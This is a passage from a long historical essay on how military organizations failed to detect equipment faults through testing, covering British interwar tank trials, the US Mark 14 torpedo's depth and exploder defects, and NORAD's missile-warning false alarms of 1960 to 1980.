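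But the army had evidence about guns besides the flags. German field guns and anti-tank rifles had knocked out British tanks in the First World War, and interwar tanks could not survive a direct hit from even a small existing high-velocity gun. Tests on a firing range could have supplied the figure that the umpires had to guess. The commander of the force and the general staff had also described the weakness in writing after the first trials. By 1928, therefore, the failure had occurred and some officers had recognized it, but the army did not correct it until 1942. When the military writer Victor Germains raised the same objections in print, the *Army Quarterly* dismissed them as "theoretical rather than practical".

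*A Break in the Clouds* (2024), an article on how navies learn from war, argues that an observation is often lost because it does not fit a service's identity or its preferred way of fighting. In the British case, the operators had the strongest preference. Tank officers knew their machines better than anyone, yet they explained the defeats away, while Burnett-Stuart, the general directing the exercises, designed them to find the faults. The experienced aviators on *Langley* had also misjudged their equipment, by expecting too little of it.

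*Playing War* (Kendall, 2022) proposes that peacetime experiments are valuable mainly for building agreement inside an organization and do not reveal what a future war will be like. Its cases are American exercises from the 1980s to 2002, but the idea also fits the British trials, where the army reached a consensus that was wrong. It fits the Fleet Problems less well, because although they won over some officers, including Pratt, they also produced results that nobody had been arguing for, such as the finding that submarines could not keep up with the fleet they were supposed to scout for.

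## The Mark 14 torpedo, 1926 to 1943

When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Mark 14 torpedo, the main weapon of American submarines, had three defects. It ran too deep, its magnetic trigger often went off early or not at all, and its back-up trigger tended to fail on a square hit. Neither the Fleet Problems nor years of firings on the Navy's test range had revealed any of these defects. The Navy took until the autumn of 1943 to correct all three.

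Torpedoes were the closest thing to an autonomous weapon in the fleets of the time. Milford's *Torpedoes Through the Thirties* calls them the first guided missiles, and the Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal* describes the Mark 14 as, in effect, a small robot submarine. The Mark 14 was about 20 feet long and weighed a ton and a half. Compressed air pushed it out of the tube, and steam turbines then drove it up to 4,500 yards at 46 knots, or 9,000 yards at 31.5 knots. A gyroscope kept it on course, and a water-pressure gauge worked its horizontal rudders to hold a chosen depth. A trigger, which the Navy called an exploder, set off the warhead when it sensed a ship. Nobody could correct the torpedo after it left the tube.

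The Bureau of Ordnance, the Navy's technical office for weapons, developed the Mark 14 at its torpedo station in Newport, Rhode Island, which had a monopoly on American torpedo work from 1923. Buford Rowland and William Boyd's official history of the Bureau (1953) describes the results frankly in a chapter reproduced in ibiblio's *Torpedoes*.

### Why it ran deep

Water pressure rises steadily with depth, so a torpedo can find its depth by measuring pressure. The Mark 14's mechanism steered down when the gauge measured too little pressure for the chosen depth, and up when it measured too much. This works if the gauge receives the pressure of still water at that depth. On a moving torpedo it usually doesn't, because water speeds up as it flows around the hull, and faster water exerts less pressure on it.

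The possible size of the error depends on speed. Water that meets the tip of the nose at speed *v* and stops there exerts an extra pressure of ½ρ*v*², where ρ is the density of water. A column of water of height *h* exerts a pressure of ρ*gh*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Setting the two equal gives the height of water that would produce the same extra pressure, which engineers call the velocity head:

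*h* = *v*²/2*g*

At 30 knots, or about 51 feet per second, the velocity head is just under 40 feet of water, and at 45 knots it is just under 90. Frederick Milford gives slightly lower figures, 39 and 88 feet, in *The Great Torpedo Scandal, 1941-43* (1996), an article for the Naval Submarine League. The velocity head is two and a quarter times as large at 45 knots as at 30.

Away from the tip of the nose, the pressure error is a fraction of the velocity head and can be positive or negative. Levy's *Pressure Distribution Measurements on the MK 14-1 and MK 15-1 Torpedoes* reports wartime tests on models two inches across. The pressure on the hull was lower than in still water along about 83 percent of the Mark 14's length. At any point, the shortfall was proportional to the velocity head.

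The Mark 14's depth gauge took its reading in the tapered rear section, at a point where the pressure was low. Earlier torpedoes had carried the gauge farther forward. Newport moved it when it adopted a new depth control, because there was more room at the back and the rudders were close by. If *k* is the shortfall at that point as a fraction of the velocity head, and both depths are in feet, then

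gauge reading = true depth − *k* × *v*²/2*g*

The mechanism steered until the reading matched the chosen depth, so the torpedo settled too deep by *k* × *v*²/2*g*.

The total error turned out to be about 10 feet. Newport attributed four feet to the warhead, which was heavier than the dummy head used in tests. If that was right, the flow of water accounted for the other six. At 46 knots the velocity head is about 94 feet, so *k* need only have been 0.064. With the same *k*, the flow would make a torpedo at 31.5 knots run less than three feet too deep. This split is rough, but it shows how a slightly misplaced gauge that mattered little in a slow torpedo could cause a large depth error in a fast one.

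Newport missed the error on its range, even though it measured depth there with a separate instrument, the depth and roll recorder inside the dummy head. The recorder also worked by measuring water pressure, and its opening was just behind the curved nose, where the pressure was low by almost the same amount as at the depth gauge. Vose (2004), in *The Reasons for Failure of our World War II Naval Torpedoes*, describes the recorder as a very accurate English instrument that the staff tested before and after each run. He remembers the station from his teens, when his father was its production officer.

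Suppose the crew set a torpedo for 10 feet and the flow of water made it run at 16. The depth gauge and the recorder would both read 10 feet. Testing either instrument in a tank would have shown nothing wrong, because the error existed only when the torpedo was moving. This is the clearest example of a shared blind spot, since the failure occurred on essentially every fast run and the recorder never showed it.

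A torpedo leaves a hole where it passes through a net, so nets offered a crude check on depth that didn't share the recorder's error. Newport occasionally tried this, but when the nets and the recorder disagreed, it discounted the nets. It reasoned that a net swings up in the slightest current, so a hole 20 feet down the net may be less than 20 feet below the surface. This effect is real but too small to explain the disagreement. For a torpedo running at 10 feet to leave a hole 20 feet down a straight net, the net would have to lean 60 degrees from the vertical.

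### The magnetic trigger and its back-up

After the First World War, navies gave their large warships better protection against torpedoes hitting the side. The Bureau therefore sought to explode torpedoes beneath a ship's unarmoured bottom. Work on a magnetic exploder began at Newport in 1922 and led to the Mark 6, which the Mark 14 carried.

A ship's steel distorts the Earth's magnetic field. As the torpedo passed through the distorted region, changes in the horizontal part of the field produced a voltage in a coil, and electronic tubes used this signal to release the firing pin. Milford explains that where the Earth's field points steeply downward, the horizontal part changes fastest almost directly under the keel, where the torpedo should explode. He puts the field's inclination at about 60 degrees at Newport. The field is level at the magnetic equator, so a device that works well at Newport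 may work badly near the magnetic equator. American submarines did much of their early fighting around the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies.

The shape of a ship's magnetic field may also have made torpedoes explode too early. Gundersen (1998), in *The History of the Naval Torpedo Tracking Ranges at Keyport*, writes that designers pictured the field as a hemisphere below the hull, when it may have been more like a thick disk. A torpedo running at a shallow depth would then meet a strong field and explode 50 to 150 feet from the ship.

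The Mark 6 also had a contact exploder as a back-up. The shock of hitting a ship released a firing pin, which a spring drove into a small explosive cap. The pin moved at right angles to the torpedo's path, so a sudden stop pressed it hard against its guides and could bend them. If they bent, the pin struck the cap too weakly or missed it.

Speed again mattered. An object that stops from speed *v* within a distance *s* has an average deceleration of *v*²/(2*s*), so the force rises with the square of the speed. Milford notes that the same contact mechanism worked well in a 33.5-knot aircraft torpedo. At the Mark 14's 46.3 knots, the forces were 1.9 times as large. Glancing hits produced smaller forces and set off the warhead more often, so the captains who aimed best got the most duds. Newport had noticed the friction in the late 1930s and fitted a stronger spring, but later increases in speed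 cancelled out the improvement.

### Tests that had to return the torpedo

A Mark 14 cost about $10,000, roughly as much as a fighter aircraft without its engine, and the Navy was short of money throughout the Depression. Newport test-fired its torpedoes in a way that let it recover them. Each torpedo carried a dummy head filled with water, which was expelled at the end of the run so that the torpedo would float. For years this head weighed about the same as the warhead. The Bureau then increased the explosive in stages from 507 pounds of TNT to 668 pounds of the more powerful Torpex, and the tests became less and less like firing a live torpedo.

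The fleet's own practice firings were no more realistic. Crews set their torpedoes to pass beneath the target ship to avoid damaging the ship or the torpedo. They therefore never learned whether the contact exploder worked, and nobody checked how far beneath the ship the torpedoes passed.

On 8 May 1926, the Navy tested the magnetic exploder on an old submarine, *L-8*. Rowland and Boyd write that the first shot sank it. But *A New Perspective*, in The Submarine Review, reproduces photographs of two shots, one of which passed under the hull without exploding. Matthews (2011), in *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study*, also counts one failure in two shots. At 95 percent confidence, that result is consistent with a true success rate of anywhere from about 1 to 99 percent. The Navy still did not test the magnetic exploder destructively again before the war.

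Gentler tests continued. Vose recalls that Newport checked whether the exploder reacted to a simulated steel hull on the range. Matthews mentions an expedition to the equator in the early 1930s to measure the magnetic field of the cruiser *Indianapolis*, so someone had evidently considered the effect of latitude. Most testing still took place near Newport's latitude.

Secrecy prevented the fleet from filling the gap. The Bureau locked away the manuals and issued torpedoes with a dummy exploder, the Mark 5, which lacked only the magnetic feature. Vose was not allowed to know what went on behind the painted windows of the assembly shop. The Bureau did not start to train selected officers on the real device until the summer of 1941. By then Britain, Germany and Italy all had magnetic exploders. Rowland and Boyd point out that the fleet constantly fired torpedoes under targets, which would have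 been a good test of a magnetic exploder, although crews learned nothing about depth from it.

Operators recognized one fault in the torpedo and a central investigation found another, but neither of these clear warnings led to a working torpedo. In 1938, half the torpedoes that a destroyer command fired off Coronado, California, failed to work properly, and many surfaced with mud on their heads in water 90 feet deep. The Bureau sent an officer, who paid more attention to signs of rough handling than to the mud. In 1939, the Newport station itself reported that magnetic exploders were going off early. A physicist spent about a week there, found four causes and told the Bureau that the station's engineers were not testing the device properly. The Bureau ordered changes, but they were inadequate.

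### Eight months to measure a depth

In October 1941, Newport tested the Mark 14 again and concluded that it ran four feet too deep. Nobody told the submarine commands.

Captains soon had their own suspicions. According to Cox's *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (2017), *Sargo* fired at several ships on 24 December without a hit, although the last four shots had a textbook set-up. Its captain had his crew disable the magnetic feature during that patrol, which didn't help and got him into considerable trouble. Matthews cites a count of 45 attacks in the first weeks of the defence of Luzon, in the Philippines, in which submarines fired at least 96 Mark 14s and sank three ships.

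In late January 1942, the Bureau sent a team to Pearl Harbor to inspect the torpedoes and the crews. Matthews quotes a staff officer who was there and recalled that the team's leader turned a gyroscope backwards during a drill. The officer noticed the mistake and corrected it. By his account, the leader found no fault with the crews' procedures but blamed the crews for all the torpedo problems in his report. The account relies on the memory of one officer, who was annoyed, but the Bureau did keep insisting that the Mark 14 ran at its set depth.

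Rear Admiral William Blandy, who led the Bureau, then ordered more tests at Newport. These confirmed an error of four feet in February and March, and the Bureau finally informed the submarine force on 29 April, though the true error was more than twice as large.

Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood took command of the submarines in Western Australia that spring. One of his captains, James Coe of *Skipjack*, had complained in a patrol report about travelling 8,500 miles to learn something the Navy could have found out "any morning within a few miles of a torpedo station". The Naval Historical Society of Australia's *Local Australian/USA Submarine Initiative Helps Turn the Tide of War Against Japan* (2025) describes how Lockwood acted on the complaint. His staff strung a fishing net across Frenchman's Bay, near Albany, and on 20 and 21 June *Skipjack* fired three torpedoes through it. They ran an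 average of 11 feet too deep. By then, American submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes in the war.

The Bureau objected that Lockwood's men had not balanced the torpedoes correctly, although according to another article from the Naval Submarine League, the test torpedoes weighed the same as live ones. On 18 July a second submarine, *Saury*, repeated the test with similar results. Admiral Ernest King, by then the Navy's most senior officer, told the Bureau to run proper tests. According to Defense Media Network's *The Mark 14 Torpedo Scandal*, even King lacked direct authority over the bureaus, but this time the Bureau complied. On 1 August it announced a depth error of 10 feet.

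Captains could now subtract 10 feet from the depth setting, even though no one yet understood the cause. The permanent repair moved the pressure opening into a flooded space in the middle of the torpedo, where the water was nearly still.

### How each fault hid the next

Early in 1942, the Bureau recommended setting torpedoes with magnetic exploders to run 10 feet below the enemy's keel. With the depth error, they ran about 20 feet below it, often too far for the exploder to react. Once captains corrected the depth, torpedoes entered the ship's magnetic field from the side, and many exploded before reaching the ship.

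Submariners thought about 10 percent of their shots exploded early, while the Bureau estimated no more than 2 percent. It was hard to tell who was right, because through a periscope an explosion just short of a ship looks like a hit. On 9 April 1943, *Tunny* fired ten torpedoes at three Japanese aircraft carriers from close range. In Cox's account, seven would have hit but exploded too soon, and only one carrier suffered even light damage. Decoded Japanese radio messages also mentioned early explosions, which gave Lockwood evidence that did not depend on his captains' eyesight or honesty.

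Lockwood, who had moved to Pearl Harbor, asked Admiral Chester Nimitz, the commander of the Pacific Fleet, for permission to disable the magnetic feature. Nimitz gave the order on 24 June 1943. (Rowland and Boyd date it a month later.) Rear Admiral Ralph Christie, Lockwood's successor in Australia, had helped to develop the exploder at Newport and kept it in use for about another six months. He feared that if he gave it up too, the Navy would abandon the idea for the rest of the war.

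Without the magnetic feature, the torpedo depended on its contact exploder. The contact exploder could fail only if a torpedo hit a ship, and many earlier torpedoes had passed underneath or exploded on the way. One fault could even offset another, because a torpedo aimed at a ship's side might run too deep, pass under the hull and set off the magnetic exploder, and the captain would record a success.

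On 24 July, *Tinosa* found a huge Japanese tanker, crippled it and kept firing at the motionless ship, using 15 torpedoes in all. About a dozen hit, but most of those failed to explode. The captain took his last torpedo home, where inspectors found it in good condition.

Lockwood then had live torpedoes fired at an underwater cliff on the Hawaiian island of Kahoolawe, on 31 August according to Matthews. The first two exploded, but the third did not, and a diver went down 55 feet to attach a line to it so that the crew could take it apart. The impact had deformed the guides of the firing pin. To find out why, Lockwood's men dropped dummy warheads onto steel plates. Rowland and Boyd give the height as 900 feet, which looks like a misprint, since the calculated height for a falling object to reach 46 knots is about 94 feet. Most exploders failed when the warhead landed squarely, and fewer failed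 when the plate was tilted at 45 degrees.

The workshops at Pearl Harbor made a lighter firing pin from a strong aluminium alloy. Gundersen adds that some of the metal came from the propellers of Japanese aircraft that had attacked the base. By October 1943 the Navy had a dependable torpedo.

### The Bureau's defence

The Bureau had reasons to doubt the captains. In mid-1943, the submarine command at Pearl Harbor reported more than 600 hits from over 1,800 torpedoes, and only nine failures of the contact exploder. Using the same equipment in the same waters, some captains hit with more than 60 percent of their shots and others with less than 10 percent, which suggested that skill was a large part of the problem. Cox accepts that some of the captains the Navy removed in 1942 were too timid.

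Captains also filed misleading reports. Their superiors had forbidden them to touch the exploder, so several secretly disabled its magnetic feature and then reported good results without mentioning the change. The Bureau thus received praise for a device that the captains had switched off. Superiors were also counting every torpedo, so other captains exaggerated the size of their targets to justify firing extra ones. These reports lowered *d* for everyone who read them.

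People still disagree about who deserves the credit. The historian Clay Blair, whom Defense Media Network quotes, wrote that submariners found and fixed every defect in the field over the Bureau's stubborn opposition. Milford calls a similar claim by a distinguished submariner, that the operating forces had no help from Newport or Washington, "certainly an overstatement", though he thinks the scandal lay in the Bureau's refusal to check complaints quickly. Newport had detected part of the depth error before the war. In the summer of 1943, the Bureau fired torpedoes at armour plates in Chesapeake Bay and found the same fault in the firing pin as the men in Hawaii. The Bureau preferred a stronger spring, and the final design combined this with the lighter pin from Hawaii.

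Milford is more convincing about the contact exploder. On depth, the submariners' claim is stronger, because Newport had settled on an error of four feet and looked again only after the fishing-net test. The submariners were also first to give up the magnetic exploder, although switching it off did not repair it. *A New Perspective* defends the Bureau by pointing to the much improved exploders the Bureau had ready by 1944 and 1945, which is fair but does not excuse the earlier delay.

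Matthews argues that independent operational testing would have exposed all three defects before 1941. It would have done so only if the testers had been willing to lose torpedoes. Ordinary crews had fired the torpedoes for years and, apart from incidents like the one off Coronado, noticed no defects because they followed the same thrifty rules as Newport. But some good tests would have been cheap. Matthews points out that Newport could have dropped a dummy warhead from a crane, as Lockwood's men later did.

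Outsiders might also have asked better questions. Milford contrasts Newport with the Naval Research Laboratory, which shared its equally secret work on radar with the Army and Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1937. In 1943 Blandy reprimanded his own Bureau and ordered that no torpedo device become standard until it had passed tests as close as possible to battle conditions. The developers of American air-to-air missiles had to relearn this lesson during the Vietnam War.

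### German and Japanese torpedoes

The German navy had almost the same failures. Its torpedoes ran at the wrong depth, its magnetic exploder was unsatisfactory and untested, and its contact exploder didn't work at certain angles. Many officials ashore reacted much as the Americans did. The Germans had foreseen the problem of latitude and given the exploder an adjustment for it, but this worked badly and they soon abandoned the device. Grand Admiral Erich Raeder had four senior officers court-martialled, and the court found them guilty. The British also had trouble with their magnetic exploder and quickly returned to contact exploders. It is hard to attribute a mistake made by three navies to the arrogance of one torpedo station.

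Japan's navy did better. It considered magnetic exploders unreliable and chose instead a fast torpedo with a very large warhead that exploded on contact. It worked on this oxygen-fuelled torpedo, the Type 93, from the early 1920s until 1935, through several accidental explosions, and carried out many live firings against target ships. The Type 93 could travel 12 nautical miles at 50 knots with more than 1,000 pounds of explosive. Cox reports that an informant described it to the American naval attaché in Tokyo in 1940, and that the Bureau of Ordnance dismissed the report because its staff did not believe Japan could have built a better torpedo than theirs. In the war the Type 93 proved reliable and sank many Allied ships.

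Live firing doesn't fully explain this, since a plain contact exploder also has fewer ways to fail. But a few live shots at a steel hull would probably have exposed the fault in the Mark 14's contact exploder in the 1930s, whoever had fired them. In 1943, submariners in Hawaii and engineers in Chesapeake Bay found the fault within weeks of each other, once both let torpedoes hit something hard. Neither the fleet nor the station had done so before the war, and both had missed it. The realism of the test seems to have mattered more than who ran it, although the submariners, whose lives depended on the result, were the first willing to use up scarce torpedoes on testing.

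## Air defence and missile warning computers, 1952 to 1980

Firing a few torpedoes at a cliff exposed the Mark 14's last fault. The US Air Force could not test its defences against a Soviet nuclear attack as directly, because no attack ever came, so it tested them against simulated raids and its own bombers. It also learned a good deal from false alarms, which tested its warning crews more severely than any planned test.

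In the first American control centres for air defence, crews watched radar screens, called out positions and plotted them by hand on a board. These centres performed worse than the Air Force had hoped, although their equipment was good. Engineers set out to give much of the work to a computer, while psychologists studied how crews could do the same work better.

### What SAGE left to people

The SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment) computer system grew out of work at the Lincoln Laboratory in Massachusetts. *Early Advances in Radar Technology for Aircraft Detection* (Clark, 2000) describes how the early version sent data from all the radars over leased telephone lines to one computer. The computer turned successive echoes into tracks, helped operators with their command tasks and guided fighters towards their targets.

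People still decided whether a track was hostile and which weapon to use against it. They also had to mask false targets before the computer could track real aircraft, because the radars of the early 1950s could not fully suppress echoes from mountains, buildings, rain and birds.

Smithsonian Magazine's *This Is Only a Test* describes how crews identified aircraft. They treated an aircraft as peaceful if it kept to its flight path, with some allowance for weather and pilot error. If it strayed, they tried to reach it by radio, and if that failed, a fighter took off to look at it. Under this rule, a bomber that flew an airliner's route on time would have passed as an airliner, however accurately the computer tracked it.

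### Forty men and a simulated sky

RAND, a research organization that worked for the Air Force, set up its Systems Research Laboratory in Santa Monica in 1951. Its staff included the psychologists John Kennedy, Robert Chapman and William Biel and the mathematician Allen Newell. They built a working model of a control centre and ran four experiments in it between 1952 and 1954. Each experiment took about forty men and six weeks. The men handled simulated air traffic and were as free as a real crew to decide how to work. The psychologists gradually made the traffic harder and told the crew how well it had done.

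Crews eventually handled several times their initial load on the same equipment, largely by rearranging their own work. They learned which aircraft could not be a threat and spent little effort on them. Anyone who measured the centre's capacity in the first week would have badly underestimated it, much as *Langley*'s experienced aviators had underestimated their flight deck.

The feedback mattered because a crew that overlooks a bomber in ordinary work may never find out. In the laboratory, the psychologists had written the traffic themselves, so they knew about every aircraft the crew had missed. This raised *d*, the chance of recognition, but only for the kinds of attack the psychologists had thought of.

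It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from feedback and how much from practice. There were only four crews, and *Simulating Systems Expertise*, a historical study of the laboratory, reports that the psychologists struggled to stay detached because the simulation needed their constant intervention.

The Air Force was convinced anyway, and the laboratory's early findings became the principles of the System Training Program, which took simulated raids to crews in the field. The System Development Corporation, a spin-off from RAND, ran the program. *The Systems Research Laboratory's Air Defense Experiments* concludes more broadly that complex systems perform as their owners want only if designers and managers leave people room to adapt them. By the time the Air Force declassified many of the findings, SAGE had replaced the manual centres where crews had made such adaptations.

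### Sky Shield

The Air Force needed live exercises to find out whether real radars would detect real bombers, which simulated raids could not show. It held the largest of these exercises, called Sky Shield, from 1960 to 1962, and airlines had to stop flying during them. The second Sky Shield exercise involved about 1,800 fighters, 250 bombers and 270 batteries of anti-aircraft missiles, according to the 142nd Wing's *Remembering Operation Sky Shield II, October 14-15, 1961*.

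The defences had serious weaknesses. Mola reports in *The Day Nobody Flew* that groups of up to four aircraft got through the early-warning system even though they flew at the altitude where it tracked best. The choice of altitude was artificial, but it favoured the defenders, so the result is stronger evidence of weakness than a successful low-level raid would have been.

Strategic Air Command (SAC), which supplied the attacking bombers, still flew the high-altitude formations of the Second World War. Johnson (2025), in *Operation Sky Shield*, finds that exercises between 1960 and 1963 also exposed the faults of these tactics and prompted SAC to send bombers in singly and at low altitude. Evidence against high formations had already been growing for some time, but SAC changed its tactics after its own crews had flown against a modern defence.

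In September 1962, during Sky Shield, hundreds of Air Force training jets flew along airline routes so that air traffic controllers could practise landing all aircraft at short notice. Controllers soon stopped rehearsing this. Mola writes that the procedure was long forgotten by 2001, when hijackers attacked New York and Washington and controllers had to clear the sky for real.

### The moon over Thule

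Missiles left much less time for warning than bombers did. A missile from the Soviet Union would take 33 to 46 minutes to reach the United States, and the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System was supposed to give at least 15 minutes' notice. Its first radar station, at Thule in Greenland, officially began initial operations on 1 October 1960. Four days later, the rising moon set off the highest level of alarm at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command in Colorado.

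Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the Air Force's own account, describes the four search radars at Thule. Each had a fixed reflector 165 feet high and 400 feet wide, and sent out two flat fans of radio waves, at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon. A climbing missile would cross the lower fan and then the upper one, and the computer would use the missile's position, course and speed to work out where it would land.

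The search radars had a range of about 2,500 nautical miles, and the moon is nearly a hundred times as far away. An echo takes about three hundredths of a second to return from the edge of that range and about two and a half seconds to return from the moon. But when a radar sends out pulses in quick succession, it is hard to match each echo to its pulse. An old pulse's echo from a distant object can therefore look like a new pulse's echo from a much closer one.

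In 1957 the Air Force had asked for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects. No one considered the moon when designing it, and the problem came to light only in use (Wright, 2015, *The Moon and Nuclear War*). But the station had gone into use before its tests were finished. Contractors were still calibrating the equipment and did not complete their checks on the search radars until the winter. The Air Force had also postponed the tracking radar for lack of money, though it was partly intended to reduce false alarms. Because the moon appears regularly, running the search radars for a month or so before connecting them to Colorado would very probably have exposed the fault.

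NORAD's staff judged the alarm false because the computer predicted no impacts. The moon had taken 20 minutes to climb from one radar fan to the other, about half the flight time of a missile, so presumably its path fitted no missile trajectory. Wright notes that some accounts describe a calm check in the command post and others something close to panic. He also reports that the warning came with a stated certainty of 99.9 percent.

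Engineers soon found a way to keep the moon's echoes out of the computer. More false alarms came from vehicles driving near the reflectors and from the signal generators that technicians used to maintain the receivers. These appeared in only one of the two radar fans, so NORAD's staff discounted them. Satellites and their fragments then began to cross both fans, so the staff could not discount these alarms in the same way, and the stations needed another modification in July 1961.

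### A test attack on live screens

By 1979 NORAD depended on the 427M computer system, which had 84 computers and more than 10 million program instructions. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) reports that the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Air Force had insisted on standard military computers that were too small for the job, and that four separate contract offices had supervised eight contractors. The system was on line in 1979, but the Air Force did not expect it to reach initial operational capability until November 1981. NORAD was therefore still developing software for a system it already relied on, and it had no separate copy for testing.

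On 9 November 1979, someone was testing the 427M computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack. The simulated attack appeared simultaneously on NORAD's live warning display and on screens at SAC's headquarters in Nebraska and in the Pentagon. Newspapers reported that a staff member had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because nobody could explain how the test data had reached the live display. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure.

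The attack looked real because programmers had written it to resemble an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missile silos, as Wright (2015) explains in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. William Odom, a military aide, woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, to tell him that 250 missiles were on their way, then rang again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom rang a third time to say that the other warning systems had detected no attack. This account comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, who heard it from Brzezinski.

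SAC and the Pentagon could check NORAD's warning because they also received data directly from some of the radars and from the satellites that detected rocket flames. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, explained this to President Carter in a report attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles from submarines, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and had picked up none. Officers noticed such contradictions within a minute and conclusively judged the attack false in less than six minutes. By then, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard, had taken off or were about to.

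The earlier formula for the chance of finding a failure assumes that a trial can only reveal failures. On a live system it can also cause them. If each test has a probability *c* of disturbing the users, *n* independent tests will disturb them at least once with probability

1 − (1 − *c*)^*n*

This has the same form as the chance of discovery, so the risk also grows with the number of tests. If *c* is one in a thousand, a thousand tests give a 63 percent chance of at least one disturbance. A careful organization that often tests on its live system may therefore have more accidents of this kind than a careless one that seldom tests.

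NORAD responded by reducing *c*. Testing less would have been a poor remedy for a system as faulty as 427M. NORAD first forbade anyone to connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned, then spent $16 million on a separate test site in Colorado Springs with equivalent equipment. Officials approved the site in under two months instead of the usual 12 to 18, and it began work in September 1980. Engineers could then overload the software there without causing bomber crews in Nebraska to start their engines.

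### Twos in place of zeros

The next false alarms came before the site was ready. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that a chip failed in the device that assembled the messages and replaced some of the zeros with twos at random, so that 000 might become 002 or 200.

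At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's screens showed two missiles coming from submarines, and 18 seconds later, more. SAC's duty officer telephoned NORAD, where nobody had seen any launches. NORAD's staff could not see the error because they had no display of the messages they were sending. SAC had standing instructions to alert its bomber crews at any sign of attack, so the crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. SAC's screens cleared, and then showed land-based missiles.

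All the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. Their direct lines from the satellites and radars showed no attack, the numbers changed in ways that a real attack would not produce, and SAC and the Pentagon were seeing different numbers. These inconsistencies made the fault much easier to recognize than the one in November. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that many officers took this alarm less seriously.

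An engineer could have put a wrong digit into a warning message at any time to see what it would do, although no test could have predicted that this chip would fail in June. GAO attributed the alarms to insufficient software checks of outgoing messages. An audit under way after the alarms found that test plans followed the requirements well and that control of testing was excellent, at least within each segment of the system. Evidently, testing the segments well had not led anyone to protect the finished message.

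One repair was a cyclic redundancy check, in which the sender calculates a short number from the contents of a message and attaches it. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the numbers differ. The sender has to calculate the number before the message passes through any part that might corrupt it, because otherwise a corrupted message gets a valid number. NORAD also stopped testing its lines with messages in the format of an attack warning, and it installed a display of what it was sending. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct data before alerting the bombers.

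NORAD had meanwhile caused a second alarm in its search for the fault. On 6 June it ran the system in the same configuration as three days before, hoping to reproduce the error. The error recurred at 3:38 in the afternoon. The false warning again reached SAC and the Pentagon, and bomber crews started their engines. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) notes that the president's airborne command post stayed where it was.

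Investigators blamed the 46-cent chip, although Brown told a surprised Carter that NORAD could not make it fail again. Four separate analyses ruled out tarnish on its pins. The uncertainty mattered less because the new message format would also limit the effects of many faults unrelated to this chip.

### Reliable organizations and normal accidents

In the years after these alarms, social scientists argued over whether organizations can run dangerous technology safely. The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted it in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He thought accidents were bound to happen in systems that combine interactive complexity, where parts affect one another in ways nobody planned, with tight coupling, where one step follows another so quickly that people have little chance to intervene. He also thought extra safety devices might make matters worse, because they add parts that can interact.

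Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts reached a more hopeful view by studying the flight decks of American aircraft carriers in the 1980s. Jets took off and landed within seconds of each other on a crowded deck, and many of the crew were young and new, yet serious accidents were rare. The researchers credited constant training and overlapping checks, with several people watching the same landing. They also stressed that even a junior sailor could stop a landing. Crews had worked out many of these methods themselves, as Reeves's men had on *Langley*. Scholars came to call such places high-reliability organizations.

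Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested both views against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and sided largely with Perrow. He added that organizations learn poorly from their close calls. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, defence officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a wrong tape than admit faults in their design of the command system.

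Officers recognized the false alarms within minutes by checking independent data, which supports the hopeful view. Hart and Goldwater concluded that "the total system worked properly", since people had caught the machines' errors. The record beyond those two nights also supports this view. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, NORAD and the other command posts held 147 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America, and none went on to the final stage, which would have brought in the president.

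That record is less reassuring than it sounds. If officers wrongly escalated one alarm in every hundred, they would still have a 0.99^147, or about 23 percent, chance of getting through 147 alarms without a mistake. All 147 were also false alarms, so they provide no evidence of how officers would have handled a real attack. Hart and Goldwater raised this concern, asking whether crews busy hunting for the source of stray data could have recognized genuine missiles arriving behind it.

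The causes of the alarms fit Perrow's theory better. In 1979 a test scenario reached the live displays, and in 1980 the false numbers travelled in messages sent to check the communication lines. At Thule, maintenance equipment had set off alarms. The tests, line checks and maintenance equipment were all meant to make the system more dependable. But GAO considered the 1979 and 1980 failures preventable, and an error caused by one wrong digit in a message is fairly easy to understand. The coupling was also looser than in Perrow's worst cases, because many more orders were needed before a bomber with its engines running could attack. Officers had minutes to compare sources, longer than the crews of Patriot and Aegis, two later air-defence systems, would have when their computers misled them in combat.

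Redundancy works only if the back-up is separate. SAC once lost all contact with NORAD and the Thule radar at the same moment, which looked like the start of an attack. SAC alerted its bases, and crews started their engines. A bomber already flying near Thule, which did not depend on the failed lines, then radioed the station there and confirmed that it had not been attacked. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, the supposedly independent lines all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. Nobody had noticed this shared weakness.

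Sagan also argues that the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests. On 15 March 1980, between the two sets of false alarms, the Soviet Union launched four missiles from submarines near the Kuril Islands, and the projected path of one appeared to reach the United States. If the chip had failed that day, the direct lines would have carried reports of real launches.

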